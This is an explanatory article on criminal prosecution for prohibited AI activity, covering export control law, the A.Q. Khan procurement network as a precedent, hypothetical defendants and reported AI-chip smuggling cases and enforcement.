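# Criminal prosecution of individuals and procurement networks for prohibited AI activity

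## What a prosecution for prohibited AI activity would involve

Criminal prosecution for prohibited AI activity means charging a person or company, before a court that can imprison or fine, with AI work that the law forbids or with supplying that work. Few such cases exist, and nearly all of them concern sending advanced AI chips abroad without a licence. Prosecutors bring these cases under export control laws, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to certain countries, users or uses. No treaty in force makes AI development a crime, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places the international proposals at a conceptual or early negotiating stage. Draft laws of 2025 and 2026 would add the offence of training a powerful model without permission.

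### From treaty to statute to person

If a state breaks a treaty, other states can protest or retaliate, but a local prosecutor usually cannot charge anybody with breaking it. A treaty can, however, require states to pass criminal laws. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids the state to do, and to pass penal legislation to that end. In US law the Convention is "non-self-executing", as *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, points out. This means that it binds the United States towards other countries but has no force against an individual in an American court until Congress legislates. The Act that Congress passed in 1998, rather than the Convention, makes it a crime to possess or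 use a chemical weapon.

The gap between a treaty and the statute implementing it has decided at least one case. Federal prosecutors used the 1998 Act against Carol Anne Bond, who had put toxic chemicals where a woman involved with her husband would touch them. The Supreme Court ruled for Bond in *Bond v. United States* (2014). According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the Court reasoned that Congress had not meant the Act to cover conduct like hers and that the Convention did not require such a sweeping statute. Three justices would have gone further and denied that the treaty power allowed the federal government to punish her at all. An AI treaty would face the same problem, because two countries could ratify the same ban on unauthorised training but write statutes that criminalise different conduct.

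Individuals can also be prosecuted directly under international law, without relying on national law. At Nuremberg, the International Military Tribunal (1946) tried German leaders for crimes that included waging aggressive war. Their lawyers objected that international law concerns only states, and that no statute had made aggressive war a crime or set a penalty for it. The judges answered the first objection by stating that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". They answered the second by noting that the Hague Convention of 1907 had not called violations of its prohibitions crimes either, yet military courts had punished people for them.

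This is a weak precedent for prosecuting engineers under a treaty that bans some kind of AI development but contains no penal clause.

The Nuremberg judges had a written Charter that listed the crimes, and the victorious states that wrote it governed the defendants' country. At least some of the defendants had held posts in which they must have known of the treaties they were breaking. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission drew general principles from the trial, which the Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law* reprints. Under these principles, a person is responsible for an international crime even if national law sets no penalty for it. This does not cover AI development, which is not an international crime.

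### Administrative, civil and criminal sanctions

One unlicensed shipment can lead to an administrative case, a lawsuit, a criminal trial, or a combination of these. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 US statute under which most AI-chip smuggling cases run, uses "civil penalties" for fines that a government agency imposes. The table below lists those fines as administrative penalties and uses "civil liability" to mean a lawsuit.

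| | Who decides | Standard of proof | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative penalty | An administrative law judge, then a senior Commerce Department official | More probable than not, often with no need to show intent | Fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater; loss of export privileges |
| Civil liability | A court, after a claimant sues | More probable than not | Usually damages |
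| Criminal conviction | A jury or judge, after the Justice Department brings charges | Beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 20 years in prison; fine of up to $1 million per violation; forfeiture |

The agency in the first row is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the export rules for dual-use items, meaning goods and technologies with both civilian and weapons or other restricted uses. BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* sets out a procedure that favours the agency at several points. BIS opens the case with a charging letter, and the respondent has 30 days to answer. If the respondent does not answer, the judge must, on BIS's motion, accept the facts as BIS alleged them. The hearing can go ahead without the respondent. The courts' rules of evidence do not apply, and in most cases the judge only recommends a decision,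 which the Under Secretary who heads BIS can affirm, change or vacate. BIS's *Penalties* also describes temporary denial orders, which BIS can issue before any of these steps and which cut a firm off from US exports for up to 180 days without hearing its side first.

BIS has a low burden of proof. In a case published in the Federal Register against Wayne LaFleur, who had taken a vessel to Cuba without a licence, the judge asked only whether the alleged facts "more probably than not" occurred. Many of these violations are also strict liability, according to Mondaq's practitioners' guide *BIS Investigations*, so an honest mistake can still lead to a fine.

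This procedure can reach people whom American officers could not easily arrest. Nordic Maritime, a Singapore company, used US-made seismic survey equipment in Iranian waters in 2012 and 2013, after a lawyer's letter warned its chairman, Morten Innhaug, that doing so would break US law. BIS charged the firm and Innhaug separately in its own proceedings. The final order, in the Federal Register (2020), upheld the findings against both and barred them from US exports for 15 years. The judge had recommended a fine of $31,425,760, but the reviewing official found the supporting analysis incomplete and sent that part back.

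A fine of that size is far above the $1 million that a criminal court can impose per violation under ECRA, so for a big order of AI servers the administrative case may be the more expensive one. A criminal court can also send people to prison, but the burden of proof is much heavier. Prosecutors must prove every fact that makes up the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this burden in *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found, on a balance of probabilities, that a 12-year-old boy had committed an act that would be larceny if an adult did it, and the Court reversed.

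Civil liability matters less for smuggling than for supplying tools, since a lawsuit needs an injured claimant. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit under an anti-terrorism statute, the Supreme Court held that a company does not aid and abet an attack merely by offering a general service that the attackers used. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability and generative AI, treats the ruling as a sign that a criminal court would want to see much more than knowledge.

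### What a prosecutor needs

A prosecution requires an offence that was in force when the accused acted. U.S. law already has a broad one for chip exports. ECRA's penalties section, *§ 4819. Penalties* in the U.S. Code, covers attempts and conspiracies as well as completed exports. It also covers anyone who buys, stores, uses, transports or finances an item knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to. The section does not address model training. If Congress made unauthorised training a crime next year, the new law could not apply to a training run that finished this year.

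The prosecutor must also prove the accused's state of mind. Most criminal statutes require that the defendant knew the facts. ECRA's criminal penalty also requires wilfulness, which means acting while knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Helpers are even harder to convict, because the prosecutor usually has to show that they wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, rewrote prostitution ads to get them past moderation, and a jury convicted three of its officers. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. The Justice Department dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial without giving a reason.

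A US federal court also will not start a criminal trial until the defendant has appeared, whereas BIS can fine someone who never replies. If the suspect is abroad, the prosecutor has to obtain an indictment and then extradite the person, or wait for the person to travel.

Prosecutors need evidence that the court will admit. In a BIS hearing, the judge may admit anything relevant, including an unclassified summary in place of a classified document. A criminal defendant can insist on much more, which is a problem when the best proof of where servers went comes from an intelligence agency.

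Finally, the accused must have no immunity and no good defence. The Nuremberg judges refused to let officials use their office as a defence, but their ruling concerned acts that international law itself condemns as criminal. Breaking an American licensing rule is not such an act, so a foreign official accused of it has a stronger case than the Nuremberg defendants did.

### How the control on AI chips works

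The US controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022, and BIS revised them a year later. A chip that exceeds certain performance thresholds falls under control number 3A090, and a computer that contains such chips falls under 4A090. A seller of a listed product must check where it is going, who will have it and how they will use it, and must apply to BIS for a licence if the rules require one. A reseller in a third country who passes the chips on without authorisation also breaks American law, a principle US agencies summarise as "the law follows the goods" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

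Between the chip designer and the final user there may be a server builder, a distributor and several small resellers. The designer and the server builder are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, that is, to send them to a user or place other than the one declared or licensed. Under BIS guidance, a seller must ask questions when a deal has warning signs, and may not deliberately stay ignorant. Avellar and Grunewald treat cloud access as something BIS might yet regulate, so a customer who rents the same chips over the internet is largely outside these rules for now.

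Ansari, following earlier work, lists three properties of compute, the processing power used to train AI, that make chips easier to police than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because a large training run (the computation that sets a model's parameters) needs buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop a physical chip from reaching a buyer. It is quantifiable, because it can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps in a computation. Datasets and code don't have these properties to the same degree, since anyone can copy them without removing the original.

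Prosecutors currently rely mostly on excludability. An export case concerns hardware that crossed a border, documented by an invoice, a shipping record and a signed statement about the user. A training offence would probably depend on how much computation was used, for which the evidence is weaker. The EU AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US nor the UK has an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy in data centres that cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise the work, and it performs worse when the training is spread over several providers. Its results might justify an inspection, but they fall far short of proving beyond reasonable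 doubt that a particular training run exceeded a legal threshold.

### The four test persons

The four below are invented, and their stories connect. One of them is a company, which the law also treats as a person.

The broker is a Malaysian citizen who runs a five-person trading firm in Kuala Lumpur. In spring 2026 he bought 100 AI servers for $30 million and stated in writing that they would stay in a Malaysian data centre, although he had already agreed to sell them to a buyer in China. He knew from a lawyer that the sale needed an American licence, but he never applied for one. His case is the easiest to describe under ECRA because the offence exists and he acted wilfully. BIS could seek a fine of up to $60 million, twice the value of the deal, but he was never in the United States.

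The company that sold him the servers builds them in California. Its compliance officer noticed that the broker's firm had never bought a server before, and that the data centre on the form had too little power to run a hundred of them. She asked the sales manager, who was on commission, for proof. He replied that the customer was fine and shipped the servers. No message to anyone at the company mentioned China. Arrest and extradition would not be obstacles to a prosecution, which would depend on what the company knew.

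The developer is a German citizen living in Berlin. She maintains, without pay, free software that lets many separate sites train one model together over ordinary internet connections. She has written publicly that training a large model should not require anyone's permission. When an anonymous user asked whether the software could link dozens of sites in several countries, she fixed the bug that prevented this. She suspected that the user was a large laboratory but did not ask which one. No AI-training offence covers what she did, though one of the draft laws might.

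The engineer, the other party to that exchange, works for a state-backed laboratory in a country that has no extradition treaty with the United States. He had written orders from a ministry, and he led a training run of about 10^26 FLOP on the broker's servers, using the developer's software. A colleague had told him that the servers came in without an American licence, and ECRA makes it unlawful to use an item knowing of an export violation. He holds no diplomatic post, and he flies to a conference in Europe once a year.

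## Procurement networks and the A.Q. Khan case

The broker in Kuala Lumpur and the laboratory that ended up with his servers are parts of a procurement network, a group of buyers, brokers, makers and shippers who together obtain controlled items for a user who could not buy them openly. "Network" is not the name of an offence, so prosecutors charge the members individually for their own acts. The fullest example comes from nuclear smuggling. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, helped Iran, North Korea and Libya acquire the same technology, and courts in four countries tried people who had supplied him.

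### Smugglers, state buyers and ordinary suppliers

Most people in a procurement network know only their own part of the deal, or can plausibly claim to, whereas a lone smuggler knows all of it and his arrest ends it. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who trained technicians for Khan in Dubai, told German investigators he had assumed the equipment was for Pakistan until an electrician on the course let slip that he lived in Libya. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), the judgment against Urs, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich, recounts this. Tinner had an interest in saying this, and Khan's deputy contradicted him, saying that every contractor knew the goods were for Libya.

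Khan's operation began as something close to a state purchasing office, which buys for one government that pays its staff and can tell them to stop. In 1998 a German court sentenced Ernest Piffl, who ran a firm near Stuttgart, to three and a half years in prison for sending Pakistan thousands of half-finished centrifuge parts. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* identifies the intended user of his last consignment as the Khan Research Laboratories, a Pakistani government facility. In a review of David Albright's book *Peddling Peril*, Leonard Weiss writes that the operation changed during the 1990s from importing for Pakistan's bomb into an import-export business. Albright and the German lawyer Michael Rietz, who attended the Tinners' trial together, conclude in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Khan supplied Libya and Iran without his government's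 authority. They don't believe Khan's later claim that he followed orders.

Legitimate supply chains are hard to tell apart from procurement networks because both use the same lathes, freight companies and invoices. But a legitimate supplier can tell a licensing officer who the final user is, while Khan's suppliers concealed it. Marco Tinner admitted in court that he had worked under code names since 1997 at the request of Khan's deputy, and he invented two orders to give his bank an explanation for incoming payments. A firm that unknowingly sells to a network is not part of it.

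### The Libyan order

Libya wanted gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Operators link many of them into cascades, which can produce fuel for power stations or, with different piping, material for bombs. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chronology used by the Swiss court, Khan offered Libyan envoys the technology in January 1984, but little usable equipment arrived before 1997, when Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two of a newer model and ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000.

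Filling that order required people in five roles. Khan was the **designer**, who provided the centrifuge technology and negotiated with the customer. The **financier** was his deputy, B.S.A. Tahir, who worked from Dubai, passed Khan's requirements to the suppliers and paid them. The Tinners' accounts received 22.5 million Swiss francs between 1996 and October 2002 for work Tahir had ordered.

The workshops were spread over several countries. One in Dubai trained Libyan technicians, and a Malaysian company, SCOPE, made parts for the newer centrifuge. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, was responsible for the piping and gas-handling system, which the network had built in South Africa. Gerhard Wisser and his employee Daniel Geiges worked on the South African side through the firm Krisch Engineering. The Tinners were involved in most of this work. Friedrich knew about valves and who could make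 other parts, Marco ran the companies, and Urs trained mechanics and digitized the drawings.

Shippers then moved the parts, mostly through Dubai, to the state customer. One person could fill several of these roles. The Swiss defendants never met anyone from the Libyan government.

The network collapsed after the authorities intercepted a single cargo. On 3 October 2003 they stopped the German freighter BBC China, which was sailing from Dubai to Libya under a false cargo declaration. According to the Swiss court, it carried aluminium tubes and other parts that could have been used in 2,208 centrifuges. Officials seized most of them in an Italian port but missed some, which continued to Libya on the same ship. In December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors who examined the material that the United States had obtained from the ship found not quite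 enough to build 200 of the older centrifuges, and only a few parts for the newer ones. Libya had been receiving large quantities of parts for the newer model since December 2002, but could not assemble a single machine because it lacked the rotors, the cylinders that spin.

Much of this account depends on Tahir, who answered questions in Malaysia and by telephone. The Swiss judges noted that his statements did not count as testimony because nobody had formally placed him under the duties of a witness. They accepted the statements as part of the case file, which the defendants no longer contested, having agreed to the indictment.

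### What happened to the members

The table covers the nine people whose cases are best documented. "Time held" leaves out house arrest unless it says otherwise.

| Person and role | Country | Charge | Outcome | Time held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A.Q. Khan, designer | Netherlands | Trying to obtain secret information | Four years in absentia, 1983; quashed on appeal, 1985 | None |
| | Pakistan | None | Confession and pardon, 2004 | Several years of house arrest |
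| B.S.A. Tahir, financier | Malaysia | None | Release, 2008 | Four years without charge |
| Friedrich Tinner, valves and contacts | Switzerland | Aiding the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 24 months, suspended, and a fine, 2012 | Five months |
| Marco Tinner, administration | Switzerland | The same, and forgery | 41 months and a fine, 2012 | 1,237 days |
| Urs Tinner, training and workshops | Switzerland | Aiding the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 50 months, 2012 | 1,536 days |
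| Gotthard Lerch, piping | Germany | Export and weapons offences | Five and a half years, part suspended, and €3.5 million, 2008 | About two years |
| Gerhard Wisser, South African work | South Africa | Seven counts under non-proliferation and nuclear energy laws, two of forgery | 18 years, suspended; confiscation of €2.8 million and 6 million rand, 2007 | No prison after sentence; three years of house arrest |
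| Daniel Geiges, South African work | South Africa | Five counts under the same laws | 13 years, suspended, 2008 | No prison after sentence |
| Henk Slebos, supplier to Pakistan | Netherlands | Illegal export of strategic goods | 12 months, eight suspended, and €100,000, 2005 | Four months to serve under that sentence |

Sources differ on some of these figures. Albright and Rietz give Marco Tinner's sentence as 2.4 years, but the judgment gives 41 months, which fits the 1,237 days in custody reported in Libya Business News' *3 Swiss guilty of aiding Libyan nuclear program* (2012). For Wisser, the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (2007) lists suspended terms of ten, five and three years, a total of 18, plus house arrest. An American diplomatic cable published by Scoop counts the three years of house arrest as part of the 18. Slebos's case continued after 2005, and *Sentence for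 key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export*, from the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, describes a later verdict that also imposed a prison sentence.

An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence before the Libyan deal. He had worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company, and after returning to Pakistan he wrote to former colleagues asking for technical details. The appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not properly served the summons on him, without ruling on his guilt.

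### Did they go unpunished?

Butler, Salama and Spector (2006) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that most of Khan's accomplices were still free two years after President Bush had declared the network broken up. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2011) claimed that selling the means to destroy a city carried less risk of severe punishment than robbing a shop. According to TIME's *Nuclear Proliferation*, nobody from the network was in prison anywhere by the time Swiss prosecutors announced charges.

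The complaint is fair for the network as a whole. Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key people and list whole groups who were never charged, including the directors and staff of SCOPE and several Libyans. But seven of the nine people in the table have convictions that stood. Four of the nine, including Tahir, spent about two years or more in custody. Nearly all of that time came before any verdict, so a list of sentences makes their treatment look more lenient than it was. Albright and Rietz point out that detention during an investigation is often harsher than ordinary prison, because the detainee has no release date and no work.

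Observers have variously attributed the light sentences to gaps in the statutes, suspects being out of reach, political protection, and deals for cooperation. Each explanation fits some of the nine but not others.

Gaps in the law explain Tahir's case best. TIME attributes his release to weak Malaysian law, and Malaysia did not pass a general export control statute, the Strategic Trade Act, until 2010, six years after UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required states to close such gaps. The police held him under an internal security law that required no charge. This explanation is much weaker for the Swiss defendants, although Wagner (2025), in *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*, blames weak export laws along with greed and a narrow idea of neutrality. Weak laws may explain how the trade went on for so long, since Marco Tinner said that his early deliveries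 fell outside the control list because they weren't made of the listed materials. But they don't explain the sentences, because the Swiss War Materiel Act allowed one to ten years for aiding nuclear weapons production and up to fifteen for repeated acts.

Lack of custody explains only Khan's Dutch case. If he had still been in the Netherlands, an official could have handed him the summons. Political protection explains his treatment in Pakistan. The government had him under guard and had his confession, but he was a national hero and it pardoned him.

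Wisser and Geiges traded cooperation for leniency. Wisser promised to help with investigations in South Africa and abroad, and Geiges agreed to testify in other proceedings. Their pleas were also convenient for the state. Geiges's trial could have lasted three years, and prosecutors had tried to hold it behind closed doors. Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear traffic web stays secret* (2008) reported that his plea spared the government from revealing its nuclear secrets.

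Other countries probably got little from these bargains. Lerch's trial in Stuttgart ended eight months after Geiges's plea, and one of its prosecutors told American diplomats that South Africa's refusal to help had been particularly damaging because so much of the evidence was there. The diplomats' cable, published as Scoop's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), records that Germany had sent fifteen requests for assistance and that only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded. Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to Germany but sent his written statement, which TIME reports was inadmissible because German law entitles a defendant to cross-examine his accusers. After a first trial collapsed, Lerch faced up to 15 years, but the prosecutors settled for a confession and a sentence of no more than six.

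The Tinners' deal differed from the South African ones because they had cooperated years before the plea, and with the CIA. In June 2003 the family signed a one-million-dollar contract with a CIA front company. Albright and Rietz credit them with important help in breaking up the network, but the Swiss court did not reduce their sentences for it. The judges thought the family had acted mainly out of fear and for money, and working for a foreign intelligence service was itself a crime in Switzerland. The Swiss government had refused in 2007 to let prosecutors pursue that crime. Under American pressure, it also ordered the destruction of most of the seized files.

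The political protection therefore led to the bargain indirectly, by weakening the evidence. The judges found that the admitted acts deserved about five years in prison, and clearly more for the brothers' father, Friedrich. With the fines converted to days in prison, the three proposed sentences came to roughly 50 months each. The court was willing to go up to a quarter below the deserved sentence because a full trial might have ended in acquittal or run past the limitation period. It put the actual discount at just under 17 per cent for the brothers and no more than 25 per cent for Friedrich.

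None of these explanations fits Slebos, who got a short sentence even though he lived in the Netherlands, which had a law against what he did. He had already received a one-year sentence in 1985. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* reports that an appeal court reduced it to six months, suspended, because the prosecution had not proved that he intended a nuclear use. In 2005, according to Dawn, prosecutors asked for only 18 months.

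The structure of the network also reduced the sentences. The Swiss judges reasoned that spreading weapons of mass destruction usually takes many people, so anyone who does not lead the effort has a limited role from the start. That is fair to each defendant, but when the work is divided among enough people, only the leader qualifies for a heavy sentence, and Khan, who led this network, had been pardoned.

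Prosecutors can charge people far down a procurement network. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014) concerns a subcontractor accused of designing the controls for a 64-centrifuge cascade on Marco Tinner's orders. Prosecutors asked for a suspended penalty of 30,000 francs and a fine of 6,000. The alleged work began on 19 June 2003, the day after the date on the Tinners' CIA contract. Prosecutors had ended the weapons charges against the family at the contract date, so the subcontractor was accused of helping Marco during a period for which Marco himself faced no weapons charge.

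Courts recovered the profits unevenly. The €3.5 million taken from Lerch was meant to equal his earnings, although earlier press reports had alleged that he earned about €28 million. The Swiss court confiscated a little under 170,000 francs of CIA money from the Tinners, along with one small bank account and the proceeds of a car. It gave up any claim to the rest of the 22.5 million francs because nobody could trace the money, part of which had gone to suppliers.

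### How far AI chips resemble centrifuges

Advanced AI chips have a similar supply chain. A handful of companies make the controlled item and many resellers handle it afterwards, so a broker is the easiest part of the chain to add. The test broker does Tahir's job from Malaysia, where Tahir was detained for four years. The company in California resembles the firms that sold machine tools to Khan's workshops.

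A broker of AI servers doesn't need a workshop, because the servers are standard goods that leave the factory complete and sell in volume. Khan's network had to copy drawings, buy lathes and teach mechanics in three countries before it could deliver anything. Friedrich Tinner had built up his knowledge of valves over many years, and the network would have struggled to replace him. A competitor could replace a server broker within weeks, so convicting one disrupts supply much less.

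Seizing servers also achieves less than seizing centrifuge parts. Libya held thousands of centrifuge parts that were useless without rotors, so each intercepted component was valuable to those trying to stop the programme. If customs officers seize fifty of a broker's hundred servers, the other fifty still work.

The comparison is more favourable to prosecutors in AI cases on the question of proof, because a charge under ECRA does not require proof of purpose, whereas the Swiss prosecutors had to connect valves to a bomb. An engineer from Urenco who examined the Libyan equipment concluded that its design suited bomb-grade enrichment and ruled out any other purpose. No one could infer a server's purpose from its design, because the machine is the same in a Malaysian data centre as in a Chinese laboratory.

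The developer has no real counterpart in the Khan case. She publishes her software to everyone and earns nothing from it. Urs Tinner also handled technical information, but Khan's deputy paid him and told him what to copy. The engineer's position is closer to that of the Libyans who trained in Dubai. They worked for the state that had placed the order, and no court tried them.

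## Diversion of AI chips and the criminal cases so far

Like the test broker, most people charged over AI chips allegedly bought chips or servers on the basis that a permitted customer would use them, then sent them to China. This is diversion, but ECRA contains no offence of that name, so prosecutors charge the unlicensed export or re-export, or an attempt or conspiracy to carry one out. The broker could therefore be charged as soon as he bought the servers for his Chinese buyer, before any of them left Malaysia.

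### Resale, leasing and remote access

In spring 2026, the broker could legally have sold or leased the same servers to another Malaysian company without a US licence, provided that the company would run them in Malaysia, had no Chinese parent, was not on a US blacklist and planned no prohibited use. Although a lease does not transfer ownership, the legal position is much the same as for a sale, because it depends on where the servers go and who will use them.

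Export law covers remote access less well. If the broker had kept the servers in Malaysia and rented out their computing power, his Chinese customer could have trained the same model without any hardware crossing a border. The export rules mostly did not restrict this until 16 November 2026, when BIS announced new controls. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer chips if it knows that a data centre will offer more than a set amount of computing capacity, or will serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The capacity threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, scores just under 16,000, so about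 760 of them would reach the threshold. The licence requirement still applies to the hardware, so a person who logs in from China is not exporting anything.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Today the company in California would need a licence just to ship the broker's order to Malaysia. But the November rule cannot criminalise a sale made in the spring, so the case against the broker still rests on the onward shipment to China.

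### Chinese-owned buyers in California

RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of incorporating and now has priority access to advanced chips. Its parent company is based in Shenzhen. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published in November 2026, traced the ownership through corporate filings. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

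Buying the chips is not an offence, because a sale between two companies in the United States is not an export, whoever owns the buyer. A Chinese-owned company in San Jose can therefore buy them without a licence, although exporters have needed one since October 2023 to ship the same chips to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

RiCloud has also agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky, which had a net income of $609,000 in 2025. A customer whose business doesn't fit the product is a standard warning sign, but it isn't evidence of a crime, and the importer had publicly announced that it was moving into data centres. It would be a crime, for example, to send the servers to China without a licence, to send them to Taiwan knowing that somebody would forward them to China, or to name a false user. Nvidia would be guilty only if it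 knew that a violation had happened or was planned.

Aivres, the other company in the CBS report, used to share the name Inspur with its Chinese parent. It changed its name after the US government blacklisted several Inspur companies in March 2023, but is not on the list itself. It shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, according to trade records that the New York Times analysed. Its servers went to two companies there, Megaspeed and Aolani, which provided cloud computing to the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance. These arrangements were probably lawful at the time if the servers stayed in Southeast Asia and their owners had no Chinese parent.

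Investigators are looking at whether Megaspeed diverted servers to China. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, the company allegedly acquired servers that ended up with a technology company in Shanghai, which would be diversion if nobody had a licence. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers. The Department of Justice (2026) then took over the criminal investigation, but it announced no charges in its statement of 17 November. The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

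### The cases

In the same statement, the Department of Justice counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table covers four of those investigations and two cases in Asia. Everything in it is an allegation except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Person and alleged role | Main charges | Alleged value | Latest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
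| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Two Chinese nationals living in California, exporters | Violating ECRA | Tens of millions of dollars, by press accounts | Charged August 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global, exporters | Smuggling and unlawful export | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas October 2025; sentencing date February 2026, maximum 10 years for Hsu |
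| | Fanyue Gong, owner of a New York technology company | Conspiracy to smuggle | No separate figure | Arrested December 2025; maximum 10 years |
| | Benlin Yuan, head of a Beijing IT company's US subsidiary | Conspiracy to violate ECRA | No separate figure | Arrested November 2025; maximum 20 years |
| Super Micro-linked case, New York | Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder | Conspiracies to violate ECRA, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | $2.5 billion in purchases, at least $510 million diverted | Not-guilty plea April 2026 |
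| | Ruei-Tsang Chang, manager in Taiwan | The same | The same | Fugitive |
| | Ting-Wei Sun, broker | The same, and obstruction of justice | The same | Guilty plea October 2026; sentencing date September 2027 |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Greg Lui, owner | Conspiracy to violate ECRA, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | More than $300 million | Arrested October 2026; not-guilty plea |
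| Taiwan | Nine people | Illegal export of Nvidia B300 chips | 74 servers, about $40 million | Indicted 2026 |
| Singapore | Three men accused of deceiving server suppliers | Fraud | About $390 million | Charged February 2025 |

The New York case is the largest. Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, and was a board member and senior vice president. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name, and that the company then had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

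Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they put a number on the diversion. The $2.5 billion that press reports often give as the size of the scheme is the amount the Southeast Asian company spent on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors do not claim in their announcement that all of those servers went to China. The $510 million figure is safer for now, though prosecutors may prove more at trial.

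Sun's guilty plea has strengthened the prosecution's position. The Indian Express reports that he admitted four counts on 8 October 2026. One of them, obstruction of justice, was not among the three charges announced in March. The terms of his plea agreement are not public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and the court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

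Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. If those dates hold, the court will sentence Sun after Liaw's trial. That is the usual order when a defendant has agreed to testify, though nobody has announced that Sun will. Super Micro, which has an old conviction for exporting to Iran, is not a defendant and says that its current executives knew nothing of the alleged smuggling.

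The two Asian cases show that other governments will prosecute too. Reports of the Taiwanese case differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* mentions nine people and a September 2026 indictment, whereas GZERO Media mentions "several individuals" and August. The alleged smugglers reportedly used forklifts and shipping containers to move the servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had argued that such servers were too big to smuggle, since some weigh several thousand pounds.

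Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, so its prosecutors charged the three men with deceiving suppliers rather than with shipping the servers. The men allegedly told suppliers that the servers would stay with the declared user. K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that he did not know whether this was their final destination.

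### Routes, papers and inspections

Smugglers need a reason for the goods to leave the United States, such as a customer in a third country. Lui allegedly sent his servers through Malaysia and Singapore, and prosecutors in the ALX Solutions case allege that the defendants used freight forwarders in the same two countries. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) dates the alleged exports in the ALX case from October 2022, when the chip controls began, to July 2025. Until the rule of November 2026, a shipment to an ordinary customer in Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence, so the paperwork for the first part of the journey looked lawful.

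Much of the alleged deception in Operation Gatekeeper took place inside the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Gong's associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who posed as American customers or as buyers in countries where no export licence was required. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. The Department of Justice gives $160 million as the value of what Hsu and others exported or tried to export, although GZERO Media links that figure to the relabelling. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

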